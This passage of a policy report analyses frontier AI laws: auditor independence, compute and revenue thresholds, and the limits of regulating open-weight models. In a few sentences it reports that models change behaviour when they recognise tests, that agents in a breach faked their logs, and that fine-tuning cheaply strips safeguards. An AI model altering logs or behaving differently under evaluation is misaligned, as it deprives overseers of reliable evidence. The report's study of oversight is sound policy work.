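| California's S.B. 813 | Risk assessment | No | Developer, if it wants one |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities and safeguards | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer |
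| FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) | Adequacy | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer, from licensed bodies |
| CAISI and AI Security Institute | Capabilities and safeguards | No | Government supplies the testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | No | Developer |

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues point out that small audit firms may face more of this pressure, because one AI developer could provide much of their income. Auditors also benefit from a reputation for honesty, but Boeing's experience shows the risk of letting a company select and manage the people who check its work.

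Accenture's role at Anthropic shows how an outside evaluator can have a conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

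The usual legal remedy is to ban auditor payments that depend on the audit's result, as S.B. 813 and the FRONTIER Act both do. This stops an obvious bribe, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

Strong evidence from another field supports a better remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 of these plants. For some of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited also polluted less.

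A state could copy much of this. New York and Illinois already plan to charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, so they could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors themselves. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The method should work best for compliance audits, since a second auditor can check the same records. It would help less with audits of adequacy, where two honest experts may disagree and no measurement comparable to a pollution reading can show who is right.

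### Too few qualified people

Homewood and colleagues compare six types of firm that could do compliance reviews, and none is strong in every respect. The big accounting firms know how to audit and how to protect secrets, but they have little expertise in frontier AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo have that expertise, but they are small and had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared in 2025. A joint team could combine these strengths, with accountants running the audit and AI specialists handling the technical questions. This is plausible, because accountants often bring in outside experts for complex audits, but it could leave nobody clearly responsible for a mistake.

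METR's workload shows how few outside evaluators there are. In 2026 it investigated the Hugging Face breach, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and took on embedded work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having the same evaluator at both companies makes them easier to compare, but a blind spot in METR's methods would affect the oversight of both. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

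Part of the difficulty is funding, because nonprofit evaluators can protect their independence by refusing developers' fees only if donors will pay for skilled staff year after year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. These reports might reveal a shortage early, but the bill includes no money to fix one.

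### Partial access and models that recognise tests

An evaluator who sees only part of the evidence can give a company more credit than it deserves. Apollo's answer is "meta-transparency", its term for the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI has agreed to this. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to tell a clean result from a narrow investigation, although they still won't know what was in the records Apollo could not see.

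Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. "Our monitoring covers every internal deployment" is a useful claim to test, because a single unmonitored deployment would disprove it. Evaluators would need whatever access the test required, and a developer's refusal to grant it would be easy to explain to the public. But a developer may avoid making claims about the areas it is least sure of.

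Even full access to a model may not be enough. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that awareness of being tested affects how models behave. More tests of the same kind won't solve this, so Apollo also plans to study whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether models do so during OpenAI's everyday internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it.

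METR learned a good deal about the Hugging Face breach from one record of real use, the agents' messages to each other, but it read them only after the attack. The agents also faked some of their logs, so evaluators will need records that the models cannot alter.

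## Which developers do the legal thresholds leave out?

Audits, incident reports and adequacy reviews help only with developers the law covers. US states use training compute to decide which developers to cover, and revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties. The EU has no revenue test, and its Commission can add models that fall below the compute threshold. Both approaches deliberately leave out most of the world's AI developers, on the assumption that they are much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

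### The coverage tests

California's S.B. 53 has two tiers. In AGORA's copy of the statute, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. The revenue test only determines whether that developer is a large one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that New York and Illinois also apply their revenue tests only to large developers. People often merge California's two tiers. CSIS, for example, describes the law as covering only models whose developers also pass the revenue test.

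| Law or bill | Category | Training compute | Revenue and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk model | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test |
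| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the July text by the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. The June draft would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, but the July bill uses that figure only to define large developers.

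The state and federal tests would cover different companies. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI counts as a large developer in California if it passes the compute test, but it would not count as one under the FRONTIER Act because it has spent only $900 million in three years. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California.

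The thresholds can also leave out a fast-growing developer for a time. If a start-up's revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, California's heavier duties would not apply until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would apply its size test each month and, once fully in effect, give a newly large developer 90 days to publish a framework.

A developer's revenue includes its affiliates' revenue, meaning that of companies that control the developer or share an owner with it. Because SpaceX owns xAI, xAI can't avoid the heavier duties by counting only its own sales. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count.

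In the EU, a developer can try to rebut the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Kodama and Chen describe a successful attempt as a waiver from the AI Office. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, a power no American state has. *SB 53*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists some of the criteria for designation, including the model's size, its benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model that was unusually good at hacking.

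### How to estimate a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a formula that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised in a 2020 paper on scaling laws:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter, for a total of about six.

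Many recent models are divided into "experts" and use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula counts only these active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters can take much less compute to train than its size suggests.

Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, reportedly has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 294 billion operations (6 × 49 billion). The model would cross the EU's threshold after about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold after about 340 trillion. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so 34 trillion is a realistic amount. A training set of 340 trillion tokens would be far larger than any publicly reported for an open-weight model.

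The Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5, an open-weight model, in February 2026. Its published size is 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai reported training it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly two-thirds of the EU's threshold and 7% of the American one.

But those tokens cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which can also take a lot of computing power. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which would make Grok 4's total about twice what the formula gives. If Z.ai used even half as much for GLM-5's later training as for its pre-training, the model would be just above the EU's threshold.

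S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the computing power used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by leaving it out. The EU's AI Act also counts the computing power used to generate artificial training data, which the American texts don't mention. None of the three expressly counts the failed runs and small experiments that helped the developer design the model.

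### Where real developers fall

In practice, the state laws would very likely cover more developers than xAI and OpenAI, the only two that CSIS concludes they would cover. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. Google and Anthropic train models of similar ability to xAI's and OpenAI's, but probably don't appear in the top group because they don't publish enough information for a confident estimate.

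Most entries in the table below are therefore estimates, based on the formula, on public statements, or on what comparable models need.

| Developer | Training compute | State laws | EU | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and xAI | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimates) | Large | Systemic-risk models | Probably very large |
| Google, Anthropic and Meta | Probably above 10^26 | Probably large | Systemic-risk models | Probably very large |
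| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | At most the lower tier while revenue is low | None until it enters the EU market | Probably at most the lowest tier while revenue is low |
| Mistral AI, for Large 4 | Probably below 10^26 | Probably not covered | Depends on the number of tokens, or designation | Probably not covered |
| Z.ai, for GLM-5 | About 7 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning | Probably not covered | Depends on later training, or designation | Probably not covered |
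| Nous Research, for Hermes 4 | Small addition to Meta's Llama 3.1 | Probably not covered | Probably no systemic-risk duties | Probably not covered |

Safe Superintelligence shows how a revenue test can miss a well-funded company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and used it only internally, California would impose only its lighter duties, such as incident reporting. The company would not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until it released a model.

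The FRONTIER Act would have much the same gap, because a company needs more than $50 million in revenue to count as large, even if it has spent several billion dollars on AI. The bill's definitions don't explain what counts as revenue, so a regulator might argue that interest does. At 4% interest, a company with $3 billion in the bank would earn $120 million a year, which would put it over the threshold without selling anything. Congress could settle the matter by making high spending enough on its own for a company to count as large.

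Companies that fine-tune someone else's model are mostly outside the rules. Under S.B. 53, the computing power used for the original training and any later fine-tuning counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but whether a company is a frontier developer also depends on how much computing power it has used itself. A company that downloads a very large model and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it would therefore probably not be a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act has no wording about the developer's own use, so it is less clear whether that Act covers fine-tuners.

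Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as was used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing power.

### Why a compute test gets weaker

Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026 would need only 10^25 by about April 2028. The halving time is uncertain and could plausibly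 be anywhere from five to 14 months.

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the EU's threshold. GLM-5 is much more capable, but its pre-training took less than a fifth as many operations.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, weakens the test further. In its 2025 paper on R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's answers. The smaller model then solved about 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning. The computing power used to train R1 probably wouldn't count towards the smaller model's total under S.B. 53.

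According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power, but legislators removed it from the final text. CSIS suspects they realised that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, which a rule about distillation would not cover.

A model can also become more capable after training if its users let it work longer on each task. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which tests models on visual puzzles, reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on one set of puzzles, and about 88% with 172 times as much computing power per puzzle. The model's training compute was the same in both cases, so both would fall on the same side of a legal threshold based on training compute. Someone with a model below the threshold and a large budget for running it could therefore get more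 capability from it than its training compute would suggest.

The test is still useful despite these trends, because the most capable models are likely to remain above the threshold. The largest developers also benefit from better methods, and they combine them with more computing power. The danger is that a model below the threshold becomes capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, even if better models exist.

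A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross 10^26 operations, including some whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. CSIS points out that if models of that size go for months without serious incidents, legislators may want to raise the threshold.

### Can outsiders tell who is covered?

Leading developers often keep parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders can't use the formula. They can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether the developer used it that month to train one model, train several, or answer customers' questions.

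Financial tests can be just as hard to check. Private companies in the United States don't have to publish their revenue. The FRONTIER Act's measure of AI spending is designed not to depend on how a company classifies costs in its accounts, so outsiders would struggle to calculate it even from audited figures.

The laws rely mostly on developers to identify themselves. The EU requires them to notify the Commission when a model crosses its threshold, and New York will require large developers to register. S.B. 53 doesn't require developers to declare a model's training compute, so a developer just below 10^26 doesn't have to prove it. The Attorney General could investigate, but would first need a reason to suspect that the developer's total was higher.

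California's legislators recognised this problem. S.B. 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. The state could improve the law with little effort by requiring any developer above, say, 10^25 operations to report its total confidentially. Developers could still lie, but investigators would have a specific statement to check.

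### The case for exempting smaller developers

The main argument for exempting small developers is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year for staff, lawyers and auditors. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. If the rules drive small companies out of the market, the largest ones face less competition.

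The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that this can happen. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% for EU visitors soon after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. But the GDPR covers many ordinary businesses, while frontier AI laws cover very few, so the effect could be quite different.

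There is little direct evidence on what frontier AI laws cost developers, but training costs give some idea of which developers need protection. At $2 an hour for each chip in the example above, a single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Compliance costs of $2 million would add less than 2% to that. A company that can pay for such a run is not small by ordinary standards, so the compute threshold already exempts almost every start-up. The argument for an exemption is stronger in the EU, where a run at the threshold would cost about $14 million.

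In the United States, the revenue test mainly exempts companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. California's legislators added it to spare start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection introduced a $100 million threshold in July 2025, and later amendments raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the committee's September analysis. Those amendments also created the lower tier, which places some duties on developers below the threshold. Utah's failed bill used the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, Broadband Breakfast reports.

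Supporters of exemptions also argue that the risk is concentrated in a few companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the FRONTIER Act focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". New dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models, so a regulator with few staff should start there. It may then have some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up, although open-weight models have often caught up within about a year.

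### Newsom's warning about smaller models

When Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed S.B. 53, which kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue.

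His warning is most convincing for specialised scientific models. The committee's September analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers modified a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules predicted to be more lethal than known ones. Designing a molecule is much easier than making and using a weapon, but the system needed far fewer than 10^26 operations.

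S.B. 53 covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which can do a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs molecules or DNA sequences probably fails that definition at any size, so lowering the compute threshold probably would not bring it under the law. The current state laws have no separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^23 operations.

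For general-purpose models, Newsom's concern is harder to act on. A threshold low enough to include every model that might become dangerous would also include hundreds of harmless ones, and few regulators have the staff to examine them all. The EU's power to designate individual models is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the Commission discovers a dangerous model in time. Designation may come too late to contain a model whose weights are already public.

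### Should the law regulate models or companies?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on the company that develops frontier AI, and that the company's total spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply. The rules would cover how the company manages its security, research and internal use of AI, regardless of the size of any single model.

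A spending threshold is harder to avoid through technical changes than a compute threshold. A developer that replaces one large training run with several smaller ones might fall below 10^26 operations, but it would still be spending billions of dollars. A company-based rule could also apply before a dangerous model exists, which would help with accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face breach.

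S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act mix the two approaches. They use revenue or spending to decide which companies have the heaviest duties, but a company must first have trained a frontier model, or begun to. Its framework only has to cover its frontier models, so large developers' smaller models are mostly exempt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, is probably exempt. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million hours of chip time, which suggests around 3 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI tested the model for biological and cyber risks under its own framework anyway, but S.B. 53 probably would not have required it to.

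A company-based rule misses a small company with a single dangerous model. It could also burden a large company that spends heavily on low-risk AI, such as film recommendation systems. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would combine a company test with a model test, using lower thresholds. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if its developer had also spent over $100 million on such models in the previous 12 months.

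A rule that covered companies meeting either test would leave fewer gaps than one requiring both. A company would then have to publish a framework if it spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI or trained a model above the compute threshold. This would include Safe Superintelligence if it spent enough, and would still exempt ordinary start-ups.

### Who can change the thresholds?

Any figure in a statute will become outdated, so it matters who can change it. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or member states object.

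An earlier version of S.B. 53 gave California's Attorney General a similar but narrower power to redefine which developers counted as large. If the Attorney General decided that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the leading edge, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to promptly send the legislature a proposal. It could not add those developers to the law on its own.

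Legislators removed both provisions in September 2025. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations each year, but only the legislature can act on them. The final law merely acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need further legislation. The removed clause would have made one official responsible for watching for that risk.

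The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must choose the levels that best capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

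## What can a regulator still control once a model's weights are public?

A lower compute threshold would bring more developers under the law, but it could not recall models they had already released. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, even if the law later places new requirements on the developer. Most of a regulator's influence over an open-weight model therefore comes before the developer publishes it.

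### What release changes

Nobody can recall published weights. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or uploaded again. Corrections are hard to spread for the same reason. OpenAI can fix a flaw for all ChatGPT users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it.

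The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do either when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Safeguards become much easier to remove, because further training can strip out a model's refusals quickly and cheaply. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that people who want an unsafe version may not have to make it themselves, since a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. The framework adds that the largest open models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

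### Which legal duties survive release?

The table applies six common duties to an open-weight developer that the law covers.

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Works, if it covers modified versions | Partly, as a warning and a guide to the next release |
| Testing | Works | Works, but too late to stop publication |
| Safeguards | Works | Mostly fails, because users can remove them |
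| Security of weights | Works | Fails |
| Incident reporting | Works for the developer's own tests and internal use | Partly, and depends on outsiders |
| Withdrawal | Works as an order not to publish | Fails for copies people already have |

A risk assessment is most useful while it can still change the decision to publish. The developer of a closed model can assess it as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that an assessment of an open-weight model should cover the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, so a capability that is acceptable on a company's own servers may be too dangerous to publish.

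Testing is the one duty that release makes easier for a regulator, which needs nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download.

A law can require safeguards before release, but many of the usual ones, such as identity checks and misuse monitoring, work only on the developer's own service. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so it lasts after release until someone removes it. Developers can also publish a separate filter with the model. The filter helps honest companies avoid accidents, but anyone else can switch it off.

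A developer's duty to secure a model's weights ends when it publishes them. California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects its "unreleased" weights, and the EU's Code of Practice stops requiring protection once the weights are public. The Code also exempts a closed model from its security commitment if a more capable open-weight model already exists. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but it means one company's decision to publish can reduce what another has to protect.

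Incident reporting works only partly, because the developer may never hear about an attack carried out with a downloaded copy. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it might never start. Reports from other people therefore matter more, and S.B. 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept them from the public. Investigators may still be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Researchers are developing hidden marks that could help trace a modified copy back to the original, although people can defeat these with some effort.

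The European Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model from the EU market. This would end official downloads and any service the developer ran there, but existing copies would keep working. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit, because a developer can shut down only the computers it controls. Legislators had accepted this limit in California's vetoed S.B. 1047, which required shutdown only of copies under the developer's control.

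An order not to publish is much more powerful, but a regulator may struggle to justify one in time. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would require an imminent catastrophic risk, which may be hard to show for a model nobody outside the company has used. The weights may already be widely copied by the time the evidence is clear.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act treats some open models more leniently. Normally the developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 lifts both duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

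Many downloadable models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or puts extra conditions on companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's licence for its Llama models has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so those models probably wouldn't qualify.

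The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. Their developers must still test them and reduce their risks under Article 55, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption makes sense only where public information can replace paperwork, and nobody can tell from the weights whether a model has been tested for dangerous abilities.

The exemption therefore makes little difference to catastrophic risk, because the relevant safety duties apply only to models that count as a systemic risk, and the exemption doesn't lift any of those duties. Which open models count matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two prominent Chinese open-weight models, took about 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Both are below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate them individually for the duties to apply.

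### Open weights under American law

California's S.B. 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor sets special rules for them. It defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as any other release. The New York and Illinois laws treat open weights much the same way.

S.B. 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form outside a foundation model. A developer therefore can't rely on this exception just because a rival's open model gives the same answers.

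S.B. 53 sets no minimum safeguards, which matters more for open-weight models because the company's first decision about safeguards is close to final once the weights are public. If the model is closed, bad publicity or a lawsuit might persuade the company to add safeguards later.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

A safeguard on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only until open models catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

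This method favors open models, because a statistical tie counts as catching up. If the open model must score higher, the average gap grows to six months. Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it describes its data as imperfect.

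In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures only hacking ability and covers two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the gap with the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models it tested in 2025.

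DeepSeek's V4-Pro may be more than seven months behind the best closed models. On the simulated network, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they have no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so a determined attacker might get better results than its testers did. The results don't measure how far behind open models are in biology or any other field.

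Later tests don't suggest that the gap in hacking has narrowed further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

### What safeguards at the frontier can achieve

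Suppose a closed developer discovers that its new model can carry out a dangerous new kind of cyberattack, and blocks ordinary users from that ability. If open models trail by six months, the block might delay an attacker only that long, until an open model with removable safeguards has the same ability.

A delay is valuable if people use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Six months may be enough to repair an important piece of software, but it is a short time for replacing old hospital computers or getting every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders.

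It is also a short time for a regulator. Illinois will require one audit a year, and the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just to write the first minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If a regulator starts writing rules for open models only after a danger appears in a closed one, an open model with the same danger could be released before the rules are ready.

However, a regulator can't tell from the average gap whether a particular open model is dangerous, because a model may be able to help cause a catastrophe while still well behind the leaders. The pace may also change. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI has recorded, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

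Companies can make opposite decisions about similar models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example from May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Six days later, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1. The paper cites benchmarks on which R1 did better overall, while Epoch AI's index puts Opus 4 slightly ahead. Neither comparison measures help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if R1 could give the same help, Anthropic's safeguards could not have kept people from getting it.

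### Openness or restriction?

Publishing weights has benefits for safety. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and some research into how models work is impossible without the weights. AISI relies on them for some of its safety research. Publishing weights also helps competition, because a small company can build on a published model without paying to train one or depending on a larger rival.

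How much these benefits matter depends on the model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, but Bengio and colleagues claim this only for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous".

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, puts more weight on local control. He cites a 2024 study which found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI needs. For much of the world, the practical alternative to an open model is a foreign company's service, which means sending data to that company. Gomes argues that restrictions without a good alternative would push people towards unofficial copies and unsupervised providers.

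His concern about dependence is well founded, but his evidence that restrictions would drive AI use underground is indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what would happen if developers withheld only their most dangerous weights.

Gomes also notes that customers can weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them fine-tune it. However, the developer can see what they are doing and cut off their access. He would prefer controls built into AI chips, which could keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs. But chips without this feature would remain in use for years. A rule for large runs would also not cover the small modifications that remove safeguards, which he considers the most dangerous.

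The best argument for restricting the release of weights is that publication cannot be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later. This favours delay when a model's risks are serious and uncertain, but it gives no reason to restrict the thousands of weaker models that carry little risk.

Licence terms are a poor substitute for withholding the weights. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues write that when people modify a model and upload it again, the original restrictions often disappear.

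### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model in proportion to how safe they can show it to be. Only vetted researchers might be able to download the riskiest models, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment on a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them a copy of the weights.

Tse and colleagues use a similar idea to sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full if the risk would stay acceptable after someone removed its safeguards. The developer releases a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, and suspends the release of a red one. The framework is voluntary, so developers choose the zone themselves. It also leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. That is debatable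 after the Hugging Face breach, since people who download a model can run it without the monitoring that OpenAI has since extended to its own agents.

Z.ai says it released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows a leading open-weight developer can accept a delay. But the account comes from Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, and it omits what the partners found and whether Z.ai changed the model as a result.

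Outside testers may have little power over a developer's decision to publish weights, as the case of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes assessed it around that time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. Neither institute could require Moonshot to fix this before publication. A law could make the pause between launch and publication compulsory and let a regulator extend it if the tests went badly.

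### Testing modified versions

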